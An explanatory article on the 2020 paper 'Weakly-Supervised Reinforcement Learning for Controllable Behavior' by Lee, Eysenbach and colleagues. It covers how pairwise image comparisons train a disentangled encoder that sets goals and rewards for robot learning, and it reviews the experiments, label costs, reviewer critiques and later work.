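# Benjamin Eysenbach and "Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior" (2020)

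## What problem does the paper address, and what was Eysenbach's part in it?

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), by Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, proposes weakly-supervised control (WSC), a method for training a robot to reach goals that people care about. A person compares pairs of camera images and says in which image the door is open wider, the lighting is brighter, and the robot is closer to the door. The person also marks which of these properties matter for later tasks, and the robot then practises goals that concern only those properties.

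### Rewards and goals

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward from a reward function, which a person usually writes by hand. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action based on the current observation, to increase the total reward the agent can expect over an attempt.

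Writing a good reward function is hard. A reward for success alone is easy to define, but an untrained robot may never succeed by chance, in which case every attempt earns the same score and the robot has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add extra rewards, such as a small one for moving the hand nearer to the object. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite an earlier system that needed a reward function with five carefully weighted terms to train a robot to stack one brick on another. Extra rewards can also distract the robot from the task, because it earns them whether or not it completes the task. A robot meant for many tasks would also need a separate reward function for each.

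Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning replaces the many reward functions with one, R(s, g), which measures how close the current observation s is to a goal g. The policy takes both s and g as inputs. If the goal is to move an object to a spot on a table, the reward can be the negative distance between the object and that spot. Training maximises the expected sum of R(s, g) over an attempt, averaged over the goals in the practice set. Afterwards, a user can give the same policy any goal.

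Most early attempts still miss their goals, but hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from them. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their algorithm stores the attempt, replaces the original goal with a state the agent did reach, recomputes the reward and trains on the result. This is valid because the goal influences the agent's choice of actions but not how the world responds to them.

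They tested the idea on a toy puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits until the row matches a target. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only for rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it for up to 50 bits, which have about a million billion possible arrangements.

In the same paper's robot experiments, each goal was the desired position of one object, given as three coordinates taken directly from the simulator. The researchers had therefore chosen in advance which features of the scene mattered. A robot that sees the world through a camera has no such coordinates, which creates the problem that WSC addresses.

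### Practice goals from images

With a camera, a user can state a goal as a picture of the desired outcome. But comparing pictures pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure the distance between them, because two nearly identical arrangements of objects can differ in many pixels. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) introduced RIG, a method that first compresses the pictures with a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called latent values, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the list. Training requires no labels. It teaches the network to rebuild images accurately while keeping the latent values close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution tends to correspond to a plausible picture.

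RIG works in the following order:

1. The robot moves at random and collects images, and the VAE trains on them.
2. The agent draws a random list of latent values, z, and treats it as a goal for practice.
3. At each step the agent receives the reward −‖e(s) − z‖, where e(s) is the encoding of the current image. The reward rises as the encoded scene approaches the latent goal.
4. The agent relabels stored attempts. Half of the new goals are fresh random draws, and half are states that the robot reached later in the same attempt.
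5. After training, a user supplies a goal picture, the encoder converts it into latent values, and the policy pursues them.

Goals drawn this way resemble the images the robot has already collected, so common scenes dominate. This makes a task like opening a door harder to learn, because a robot moving at random seldom opens one. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by giving rare states more weight. The method estimates how common each stored state is, q(s), and weights the state by q(s)^α, where α is negative. With α = −1, a state half as common counts twice as much. A generative model then trains on the reweighted states and proposes the next round of goals. Pong and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, repeated rounds spread the goals evenly over all valid states. In their test, a physical robot learned to open a door in about five hours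 from camera images, without a hand-written reward.

An even spread is a sensible target if the designer knows nothing about the future tasks, which is the case Pong and colleagues set out to solve. It becomes inefficient when most of the variety in the pictures is irrelevant to those tasks.

### Why much of that practice is wasted

A VAE learns to reconstruct images, so it encodes whatever makes them differ. Brightness changes nearly every pixel, while a small block changes only a few, so the VAE is likely to use some of its latent values for lighting. A goal drawn at random from the latent space therefore specifies a lighting level along with a door angle. In the scenes with variable lighting that Lee and colleagues built, the light changes at random at the start of each attempt. The robot can't control it, so any mismatch with the goal lowers the reward whatever the robot does. The VAE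 may also mix lighting and object position in the same latent values, in which case a change of light distorts the measured distance between the object and its target.

Lee and colleagues call such meaningless tasks "chaff". The term also covers goals that the robot could reach but nobody would ask for, such as pushing a stray block to one exact spot. Their pushing scene with three objects and changing light shows how much chaff there can be. Images of the scene differ in nine properties, called factors of variation: two coordinates for the robot's hand, two for each object, and the brightness. The task is to move the blue object to a target position, so only that object's two coordinates matter.

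If each factor had ten distinguishable levels, for example, nine factors would give a billion combinations and two would give a hundred. An agent doesn't have to visit all billion, because a neural network generalizes from one goal to similar ones. But a method designed to cover the combinations evenly still divides practice among seven factors that are irrelevant to the task. SkewFit's extra weight on rare states doesn't prevent this, because unusual lighting can make a picture rare just as an unusual door angle can.

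Before WSC, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) had shown how badly this can turn out. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, they simulated a robot arm pushing a puck whose colour changed at random with every attempt. RIG could draw a goal showing a red puck when only a blue one lay on the table, and it never improved on its initial random policy. A comparison agent given the true positions did learn the task, so the pushing itself was not the obstacle.

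Nair and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no human labels. They gave the VAE the first image of each attempt as context, so the latent goal carried only what changes during the attempt. Puck colour and lighting dropped out of the goals, and performance came close to that of the agent with access to the true positions. The method filters out things a robot cannot influence, but it is less effective at filtering out irrelevant things that the robot can influence. The hand moves during an attempt, and the stray blocks may too, so both stay in the goals. A robot can learn from experience what it can move, but it needs some information from a person to know which of those things are worth moving.

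### What the person supplies

People already had several ways to provide that information, and Lee and colleagues compare the effort each requires. Writing and tuning a reward function for every task takes work. Demonstrations generally need a skilled person, and good ones are hard to crowdsource. Preferences, where a person says which of two behaviours is better, are easy to give and crowdsource. They work well for teaching one task but do not scale readily to many tasks or goals.

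WSC keeps the easy format of preferences but applies it to scenes instead of behaviours. The user names a set of factors. For each pair of images and each factor, a yes-or-no answer records which image has more of that factor, but not how much more. Lee and colleagues call these answers weak labels. The user also marks which factors are relevant to the tasks to come, a set written I. All of this happens once, before the robot starts to practise, and no person gives it labels or rewards during practice. An encoder trained on the weak labels supplies both the practice goals and the rewards.

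The formal statement of the problem leaves the irrelevant factors out of the definition of success. At test time the agent receives a goal image, and the policy π should minimise

E[ d( f_I(s), f_I* ) ],

where f_I(s) stands for the values of the relevant factors in the current scene, f_I* for their values in the goal image, and d for the distance between them. If I contains only the door angle, a robot that opens the door to the right angle under the wrong lighting has succeeded completely. The same answers about door angle also serve for every angle a user might later request, which is how one round of labelling can cover many tasks.

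Someone still has to decide which questions to ask. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2020 called this the paper's main weakness, but accepted that choosing questions is easier than writing a reward function for each of many tasks. Lee and colleagues concede that choosing the factors may take expertise, but they expect it to take much less expert effort than providing demonstrations or designing rewards.

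### Authorship and Eysenbach's earlier work

The authors posted the paper as a preprint in April 2020 and revised it in November. It appeared at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference held online from 6 to 12 December. Lisa Lee is the first author and Benjamin Eysenbach the second, both then at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Brain, a Google research group. Their co-authors were Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon, Shixiang Shane Gu of Google Brain, and Chelsea Finn of Google Brain and Stanford. The authors did not say who did what, so the method and its claims belong to all five.

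Eysenbach was a doctoral student at the time. According to Eysenbach's home page, the supervisors were Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine. Levine had also co-written the RIG and SkewFit papers. Like WSC, much of Eysenbach's work up to 2020 dealt with how a robot can learn with less help from people.

One laborious kind of help is putting everything back in place after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained two policies side by side, one to do the task and one to undo it. Before each action, the system checks the undoing policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system skips the action and the undoing policy takes over. On a simulated task where an arm could knock a puck out of its workspace, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

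In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained agents without a reward function. The agents learned a collection of skills by maximising an information-theoretic measure of diversity, and simulated robots learned to walk and jump this way. In several benchmark environments, one of the skills happened to solve the set task. The method produces varied skills, but the user cannot choose which ones.

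The following year, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine published *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019), which used learned distances between states to add planning to goal-conditioned learning.

The closest forerunner of WSC is *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019), which also had Lee and Eysenbach as first and second authors. In it, an agent learns to visit states in the proportions given by a target distribution. Without prior information, the objective reduces to visiting all states as evenly as possible, much as in SkewFit. A person with prior knowledge can direct the agent towards the states that matter, but has to express that knowledge as a probability distribution over states, which demands far more of them than answering the 2020 paper's comparison questions.

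Eysenbach joined Princeton University in 2023 and is an assistant professor of computer science there, according to the university's *Ben Eysenbach receives NSF CAREER award* (2026).

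## How does the method turn comparisons into goals?

Before the robot practises, WSC trains its encoder on the weak labels so that each latent value tracks one factor.

The labelled data consist of triples (s1, s2, y), where s1 and s2 are images and y is a list of K weak labels, one for each factor. The k-th label is

y_k = 1 if f_k(s1) < f_k(s2), and 0 otherwise,

where f_k(s) is the true value of factor k in image s. Suppose factor 1 is the door angle and factor 2 is the brightness. Then y = (1, 0) means that the door is open wider in the second image and that the second image is no brighter than the first. The name for this format is rank pairing. Each image can appear in many pairs, so 256 images allow 32,640 different comparisons.

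The set of relevant factors, I, plays no part until WSC has trained the encoder.

### Why images alone are not enough

The method needs people to answer questions because an encoder can't always discover the factors from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this for every kind of data.

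For example, suppose that images differ only in an object's position, p, and the brightness, b, which vary independently and each follow a standard bell curve. The values u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Either pair describes every image completely, but changing u alone changes both the position and the brightness. A method given only images cannot identify which pair is the disentangled one, because both produce exactly the same collection of images.

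The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, not just bell curves. Every such set of factors has infinitely many scrambled descriptions, in which each new value depends on all the old ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with unlimited data.

A network's design may still happen to favour the right description for a particular kind of image. To test how much this helps in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify good models without labels.

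Comparisons remove the ambiguity. When a person picks which of two images has the object further to the right, their answer matches the order of p. The order of u would contradict that answer in a quarter of randomly chosen pairs, so an encoder trained to match the answers cannot learn u instead of p.

Other kinds of weak supervision also work besides ranking. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that it is enough to know how many factors differ between two images, without knowing which. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio) uses changes that affect only a few factors at a time, such as an agent's actions that each move a single object. These approaches could save labelling work, but they don't show which latent value stands for which factor. A user would still have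 to find the one for the door angle before choosing I, whereas with ranking questions the user knows it from the start.

### Training the encoder

The training method comes from *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It uses three networks. A generator, G, turns a list of latent values into an image. A discriminator, D, receives two images and their labels and estimates the probability that they came from the real dataset. An encoder, e, learns to recover the latent values from an image.

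At each step, the program draws two random lists of latent values, z and z′, from a standard bell curve, and the generator turns them into two images. The program then labels this pair by comparing the lists: label k is 1 if the k-th value in z is smaller than the k-th value in z′. Writing y(z, z′) for these computed labels, the code that Google Research (2024) published for the method trains the networks on the following objectives:

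- The discriminator maximises E[log D(s1, s2, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z), G(z′), y(z, z′)))].
- The generator maximises E[log D(G(z), G(z′), y(z, z′))].
- The encoder maximises E[log e(z | G(z))], the log-probability it gives to the latent values behind a generated image.

To pass as real, a generated pair must look like the robot's scenes and have labels that fit the images. If the first label concerns the door, the generator can make that label fit only by making a larger first latent value produce a wider opening. The discriminator gives each image one score per factor, subtracts one image's scores from the other's, and multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 according to the label. A pair whose labels contradict the visible order therefore gets a low total.

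The encoder trains only on generated images, because the latent values are known only for those images. Once training ends, WSC discards the generator and the discriminator.

The equation that Lee and colleagues print for this phase differs from the objectives above. It gives every generated pair the same all-zero label, and it trains the discriminator to raise its score for generated pairs, which the generator is also trained to do. If the equation were implemented as printed, the two networks would not compete, and nothing would tie a latent value to its factor. One NeurIPS reviewer queried a different part, the encoder term, which the submitted version minimised and the published version maximises. The encoders in the experiments did track the right factors, so the remaining faults probably affect only the printed equation.

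### What the labels guarantee

Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. Take a program that draws shapes, with one latent value meant to control size:

- **Consistency** means that fixing this latent value fixes the size, whatever the other latent values do.
- **Restrictiveness** means that changing this latent value changes only the size, and leaves the shape and colour alone.

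A latent value disentangles a factor if it has both properties. The definitions apply to encoders too. For example, an encoder is consistent for the door angle if its value for the door angle stays the same when everything in the scene except the door changes.

Shu and colleagues proved that ranking a factor guarantees consistency for both the generator and the encoder, provided that the generated pairs and labels have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the generator could produce two images from the same latent door value, with the door open 20 degrees in the first and 30 degrees in the second. If the first value were raised and the second lowered by small enough amounts, the second door would still be open wider but would have the smaller value, so the label computed from these values would be wrong. Random draws would sometimes produce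 such pairs, but the real data contain no wrong labels, so the two distributions would differ, which contradicts the assumption that they match.

Shu and colleagues showed with a counterexample that ranking one factor does not guarantee restrictiveness. In it, a scene has an angle, a, and a point that is equally likely to be anywhere in a disc. A faulty generator gets the angle right but also rotates the point around the centre by that angle. An evenly filled disc looks the same after any rotation, so the generated scenes and their labels for a have exactly the right distribution. Yet changing the latent value for a also moves the point.

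Ranking every factor closes this gap. If each of the other factors depends only on its own latent value, changing the latent value for factor a can affect only a, so the factors are fully disentangled. In practice, the networks often do better than the guarantee for a single factor. Across 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained on images of simple 3D shapes, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other. They attribute the correlation to biases built into the models.

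The weaker guarantee is enough for WSC because its reward depends only on the encoder's values for the relevant factors, written e_I(s). If those values are consistent, a change in the lighting or in a stray block cannot alter the reward. In the disc example, the encoder's value for a is correct wherever the point lies, so a robot rewarded for reaching a certain angle would get the right reward. Restrictiveness would matter if WSC used the generator to draw pictures of its goals or included the other latent values in the reward, but it does neither.

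A user can therefore skip the questions about irrelevant factors, and an experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this. The generator still has to reproduce the unlabelled variation, so Shu and colleagues give it an extra random input, which the encoder ignores.

### Where real scenes strain the guarantee

The theorem assumes that every factor can be read exactly from the image. A robot's arm can hide a block from the camera, and then no encoder can recover the block's position from that image. Lee and colleagues used two cameras for this reason when they photographed a real robot with five blocks.

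Exact matching is even harder to achieve. Lee and colleagues trained on 256 or 512 images per scene, whereas dSprites, a standard test set of simple shapes, has 737,280. Some combinations of factors are also physically impossible, since two solid objects cannot occupy the same place and an object cannot stay in mid-air unless the gripper holds it.

In the task of picking up an object, such limits prevent any generator from matching the real data exactly. The researchers placed the object on the ground in 80% of the images and in the gripper in the rest, so in 64% of random pairs it is on the ground in both images and neither position is higher. The label for "lower in the first image" is therefore 1 in at most 18% of real pairs. But two latent values drawn from a bell curve give that label in half of all generated pairs.

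Lee and colleagues write that the method recovers the true factors "under mild assumptions", but this scene does not meet those assumptions. They also report that the robot scenes were harder to disentangle than the usual test sets, but that imperfect encoders still sped up learning. The support for using the encoder on these scenes therefore comes from measurements rather than the theorem.

### Practising with the learned goals

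Before practice starts, WSC encodes every image in the labelled dataset and records the smallest and largest values of each relevant latent. These limits define the range of practice goals. In the pushing scene with three objects and changing light, the encoder produces nine latent values, but a goal has only two, one for each coordinate of the blue object.

Practice then repeats these steps:

1. The agent chooses a goal, z_g. It either draws each relevant value uniformly between its limits or encodes an image stored during earlier practice.
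2. The policy pursues the goal for 50 actions in the pushing and picking-up tasks, or 100 in the door tasks. The agent stores each action with the images before and after it.
3. Hindsight relabelling gives some of the stored actions new goals. In the experiments, 20% of the goals became states that the robot reached later in the same attempt. Another 20–50%, depending on the scene, became fresh uniform draws.
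4. The agent computes the reward r = −‖e_I(s′) − z_g‖², where s′ is the image after the action.
5. A standard algorithm called soft actor-critic updates the policy. One part, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action. The other part, the actor, is the policy itself, and it shifts towards actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness. The algorithm can learn from stored actions, which makes relabelling possible.

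For example, if the goal is (0.5, −1.0) and the blue object's encoded position is (0.2, −0.6), the reward is −(0.3² + 0.4²) = −0.25. The calculation does not include the hand, the other two objects or the lighting. RIG and SkewFit instead use all of the VAE's latent values to compute the reward.

The policy needs more information than the reward. To push the blue object, it needs the positions of the hand and any block in the way. WSC therefore gives the policy and the critic a separate description of the scene, made by a VAE with 256 latent values that keeps training on new images during practice. The earlier methods use one VAE both to describe the scene and to define goals, and Lee and colleagues found that these methods worked best with only 4 or 16 latent values. Using a separate description lets WSC give the policy more detail while keeping the goals simple.

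The encoder that defines goals and rewards stays fixed throughout practice, so a policy cannot earn more reward by changing how the encoder measures success. But the encoder's values may be wrong in situations unlike those in the labelled images, and it cannot improve when the robot reaches them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest collecting more weak labels during practice.

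At test time, WSC encodes the user's goal image as RIG does, but the policy pursues only the relevant latent values.

### Do rankings give a usable distance?

A weak label records which door is open wider but not by how much, while the reward depends on the size of a difference. One NeurIPS reviewer raised this as a major concern, asking why distances between latent values should mean anything when nothing in the encoder's training refers to distance.

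An idealised calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what could go wrong. Suppose an object's position x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training succeeds perfectly. The latent value z then depends only on x, rises with it, and follows the bell curve from which the generator draws its values. The only function that meets these conditions is z = Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z.

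This function stretches the edges of the range. Moving the object from 0.5 to 0.6 changes z by 0.25, but moving it the same distance from 0.85 to 0.95 changes z by 0.61. The reward squares the difference, so the same physical error is penalized about 5.8 times as much near the edge. The latent distance between two positions therefore depends on how many of the labelled images fall between them, as well as on their physical distance.

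The stretching also affects the choice of goals. With 256 images, the latent values would typically run from about −2.8 to 2.8. If the agent draws goals uniformly from that range, they are spread unevenly over the table. About 54% fall in the outer 20% of positions (below 0.1 or above 0.9), and only 9% fall in the middle 20%.

The distortion does limited damage because z always rises with x. Along a single coordinate, moving closer to the goal always earns more reward, so the goal is still the best position. With two coordinates, a robot that cannot correct both errors at once may fix the wrong one first because of the distortion.

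Real encoders may not follow this ideal curve, because training is imperfect and the images are few. Lee and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.98 between latent values and true positions, but these cannot show whether the encoders follow the curve, since the curve itself would give a correlation of 0.977.

The same reviewer asked what would happen if a relevant factor were something like colour and, after reading the authors' reply, was "still curious" whether the distance would mean anything. Shu and colleagues state that rank pairing works only for one-dimensional factors that have an order. Unlike brightness levels, red, green and blue have no such order, so numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would arbitrarily put red further from blue than from green. Lee and colleagues included colour labels in some of the picking-up scenes but never made colour part of a goal, so their experiments don't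 answer the reviewer's question.

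## How well did it work, and how many labels did it need?

Lee and colleagues tested WSC on three kinds of task with a simulated Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot. In the pushing tasks, the robot pushes a particular object to a target position on a table that holds up to three objects. In the picking-up tasks, it lifts an object to a target position, and in the door tasks, it opens a door to a target angle. The robot receives both the current scene and the goal as colour images of only 48 × 48 pixels.

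The harder versions of each task add variety that is irrelevant to the goal. The pushing scenes add stray objects, and some versions of all three tasks add random lighting. In some picking-up scenes, the table also has one of five colours and the object one of three, chosen again for each attempt. If irrelevant goals waste practice, these additions should slow the earlier methods more than WSC.

The researchers evaluated the trained policies on a separate set of 512 goal images and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

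### Comparison with earlier methods

Three of the comparison methods used no labels: RIG, SkewFit and an adapted version of hindsight relabelling (HER). The original HER needs object coordinates, so Lee and colleagues changed it to draw replacement goals from a VAE's latent space and measure distance there. All three started with a VAE trained on the same images as WSC's encoder.

A fourth method, SkewFit+pred, tested whether labels alone would close the gap. Its VAE had to predict the factors of variation as well as rebuild the images. It learned from the exact factor values, which contain more information than yes-or-no comparisons.

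WSC learned faster than all four, and its lead over the unlabelled methods grew as the scenes became more complex. SkewFit+pred had better labels than WSC but did worse. Its labels shaped its VAE but did not narrow its goals or rewards to the relevant factors, and labels help much more when they determine what the robot practises.

The test favours WSC in one respect. WSC starts with information about which object the test goals will involve, while RIG and SkewFit have to be trained for any goal, including ones about the stray objects. The learning curves therefore show the combined effect of that information and the algorithm that uses it.

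### What the latent values track

Lee and colleagues checked the encoders by measuring the correlation between each factor's true value and its latent value on images not used for training. A VAE's latent values aren't assigned to particular factors, so for each factor they used the latent value that correlated best.

They also checked whether a latent goal determines where the object ends up. They ran the WSC policy on a grid of latent goals and compared each goal with the object's final position. For SkewFit, they varied the two latent values that best matched the object's position and kept the others fixed. The table gives the results for the target object, with 95% confidence intervals.

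| Test | x, VAE or SkewFit | x, WSC | y, VAE or SkewFit | y, WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, one object | 0.78 ± 0.28 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.31 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| Encoder, three objects | 0.12 ± 0.18 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Policy, one object | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Policy, two objects | 0.59 ± 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.37 | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
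| Policy, three objects | 0.44 ± 1.05 | 0.78 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 1.44 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |

The encoder results are clearest with three objects, where WSC's encoder still tracks the target almost perfectly but no single VAE value tracks it at all well. The VAE does track the robot's hand, with a correlation of 0.95 for its x coordinate. The VAE may have failed partly because it had only four latent values in the pushing scenes, too few to give each of the eight coordinates in the three-object scene its own. The test would also miss a position that the VAE had spread over several values.

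The policy results are weaker evidence. One interval, 0.38 ± 1.44, covers every possible value of a correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1. The intervals for SkewFit and WSC are clearly separate in only one comparison, the y coordinate with one object. With three objects, WSC's results are precise, but SkewFit's five runs varied too much to show how far it trailed WSC.

### Which part of the method helps?

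Lee and colleagues tested a variant called SkewFit+DR to separate the effects of the encoder's two roles, setting practice goals and computing rewards. The variant draws its goals from the VAE, as SkewFit does, but computes rewards with the disentangled encoder. These rewards helped slightly in harder scenes, such as pushing with three objects, but the variant still fell well short of WSC. Most of WSC's advantage therefore depends on choosing goals in the disentangled space.

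WSC's rewards were more accurate than SkewFit's, which partly answers the reviewer's objection that rankings contain no distances. The researchers ran trained policies and compared the latent distance to the goal with the object's true distance at every step. As they added objects, SkewFit's latent distance matched the true distance less closely, while WSC's remained more accurate.

The comparison with SkewFit+DR does not separate two possible causes of the improvement. Moving the goals to the disentangled space changes which goals the robot practises, and it also gives the policy each goal as two relevant numbers instead of a VAE code for the whole scene.

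One of the paper's four NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the gains came from the disentangled encoder or from the user's choice of relevant factors, and whether either would work alone. The correlations provide a partial answer. A user can't select the target's position in a VAE if no latent value represents it, so in the three-object scene the user's choice would have helped little without a better encoder.

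The paper's comparisons do not include an agent that has a disentangled encoder but practises goals over all nine factors, including lighting, which it cannot change. They therefore do not show how much marking the relevant factors helps.

The same reviewer thought the novelty was limited because the paper seemed to apply the encoder-training method of Shu and colleagues to harder data, without new theory. Another reviewer described WSC as mostly a combination of existing components but found the result effective, and a third praised the ablation study for showing what each component contributed. After the authors replied, the reviewer who had questioned the novelty said the reply addressed some of the concerns and recommended acceptance. The meta-reviewer also recommended acceptance, calling the paper a novel approach and an important step towards fully unsupervised methods.

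### The cost in labels

A set of 512 images contains 130,816 pairs, far more than a person would want to label. Lee and colleagues therefore trained encoders on between 128 and 4,096 pairs and found that 1,024 were generally enough for good performance. Each pair needs one answer for every labelled factor. The next table gives the smallest number of pairs with which WSC beat SkewFit and the number of answers those pairs require.

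| Scene | Factors | Pairs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, one object | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Pushing, three objects, changing light | 9 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Picking up, changing light and colours | 7 | 256 | 1,792 |
| Door, changing light | 2 | 128 | 256 |

If an answer takes five seconds, 9,216 answers take almost 13 hours. Labelling only the two coordinates of the target object would reduce this to 2,048 answers, or just under three hours. This would probably work, because WSC still beat SkewFit when the researchers left out the labels for irrelevant factors such as the hand position and lighting. But they tested fewer factors and fewer pairs in separate experiments, so they did not test the combination that gives 2,048.

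Learning the position of a small object takes more labels than learning a large visual change. In the three-object scene with changing light, 128 labeled pairs gave a correlation of 0.86 for brightness but only 0.44 and 0.32 for the target's x and y coordinates. The coordinate correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.81 with 1,024 pairs, and to 0.93 and 0.88 with 4,096.

The height of the object in the picking-up scene was harder still. With 1,024 pairs, its correlation reached only 0.69, while the other factors in that scene were all at 0.87 or above. This may be partly because the object is on the ground in many images, so only about 370 of 1,024 random pairs would differ in height. WSC still beat SkewFit in this scene with 256 pairs, when the correlation for height was just 0.47. An encoder can therefore be quite inaccurate about one relevant factor and still be more useful than a VAE.

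To imitate human labeling mistakes, Lee and colleagues flipped labels at random in the pushing scenes with changing light. With 5% of the labels wrong, the correlations were around 0.8, and with 10% wrong they fell to around 0.6–0.7. The researchers measured only the encoders and did not train policies with them.

The label-count experiment suggests how those correlations might affect a policy. In the three-object scene, 512 correct pairs gave correlations of about 0.7 for the target, and WSC needed more pairs than that to beat SkewFit. An error rate of 10% could therefore remove WSC's advantage in a crowded scene. But random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones. People are more likely to err when two positions are nearly the same, and those errors probably do less damage.

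### Human labels and a real robot

A program computed the labels for the simulated scenes, so no person had to label them. This was possible because the researchers chose the factor values, adjusted any physically impossible combinations and then rendered the images. They could also place the objects wherever they wanted. With a physical robot, someone would have to arrange the scenes or wait for the robot to produce them, and a robot that moves at random might rarely produce useful ones, such as an object held in the gripper.

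For a test with human labels, Lee and colleagues took 1,285 photographs of a real Franka robot arm with five coloured blocks. They used 1,029 for training and 256 for testing. The lighting and time of day varied, and a person labelled the photographs by comparing the positions of the blocks but not the lighting.

The encoder's values correlated with the blocks' positions in the image, most strongly for the red block (0.75 for x and 0.72 for y) and least for the purple block's y coordinate (0.52). Lee and colleagues call these correlations "sufficiently high" and suggest that the approach may be useful for training real robots.

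Eysenbach and his coauthors did not train a policy on the Franka, so the photographs show only that an encoder can learn something useful from human comparisons of real scenes. The simulations are mixed evidence on whether it would learn enough to train a good policy. The Franka correlations are similar to those at which WSC failed to beat SkewFit in the three-object scene, but the picking-up scene shows that a policy can sometimes do well with lower correlations.

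### Later work on weak labels and robots

A later method did take a policy trained with weak supervision to a physical robot. Qian, You and colleagues introduced DR-GRL in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It learns from pairs of images that share an attribute, such as a cup's colour. When two cups have the same colour, training enforces that swapping their colour codes leaves both reconstructed images unchanged.

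The position code is two numbers that shift the drawn cup across the image. Distances between codes therefore correspond to distances in the image, which ranking alone does not ensure.

In simulation, DR-GRL pushed cups to their targets in 85% of trials, compared with 16% for RIG and 29% for the contextual version of RIG by Nair and colleagues. An agent with access to the true coordinates succeeded in 89%. With cups of unfamiliar shapes and colours, DR-GRL succeeded in 84% of trials.

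The team then trained the encoder on 90 real photographs, used a linear mapping to match the encoder's position values to the simulated ones, and ran the policy on a real UR5 arm without further training. The policy succeeded in 73% of trials with familiar cups and 70% with unfamiliar ones.

Qian and colleagues did not compare DR-GRL with WSC, so their results don't show which method is better. Their task was also simpler in that the scene contained only one cup. They describe separating several objects in a more complex scene as unsolved, whereas WSC's encoder separated three in simulation.

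The same group later trained a network to learn object positions without labels. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023), Qian, You and colleagues gave the network separate branches for the robot, the objects and the background. The full method outperformed earlier ones on three simulated tasks, though a user still has to say which object matters. This is consistent with the proof by Locatello and colleagues, because the network's design builds in assumptions about what an object is.

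### Do better goal representations improve control?

Other studies disagree about how much disentanglement helps a robot, partly because they test different uses of it. *Representation Matters* (2020) compared several ways of encoding images for robot learning and found that more disentangled encodings made better auxiliary tasks, which are extra goals a robot practises alongside its main task. This agrees with the SkewFit+DR result. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) examined whether disentangled inputs help policies cope with unfamiliar conditions and found mostly negative results. WSC depends on the first use, since its policy sees the scene through an ordinary VAE.

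*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) isolates the part that SkewFit+DR left unresolved, which is how the policy receives its goal. The researchers trained simulated agents to reach places in mazes, using a fixed set of recorded attempts. They described each goal by its shortest-path distances from up to 256 landmarks. A program can calculate these distances exactly in a maze, so they could give the policy a perfect description, damage it by known amounts, and keep the rest of the training the same.

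The quality of the description made little difference. Of nine comparisons between exact and learned descriptions, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact one and one favoured the learned one. When a four-legged robot had to navigate a large maze, one algorithm succeeded in 30% of trials with exact distances and 32% with learned ones. It also succeeded in 32% when each goal location had a list of random numbers that contained no information about distance.

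Adding the same kind of random code to the agent's own position raised success to about 71%. A more practical code, made from sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates, raised it from 32% to 84%. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in these tasks is how the policy receives its current state.

This result has exceptions. When the researchers changed the network so that the agent's state determined which parts of the goal description it used, agents succeeded 63% of the time with exact distances and 36% with learned ones. A better description can therefore help if the network can use it. The agents also received coordinates instead of images. The network changes that helped in the large maze did not help in the two object-handling tasks they tested.

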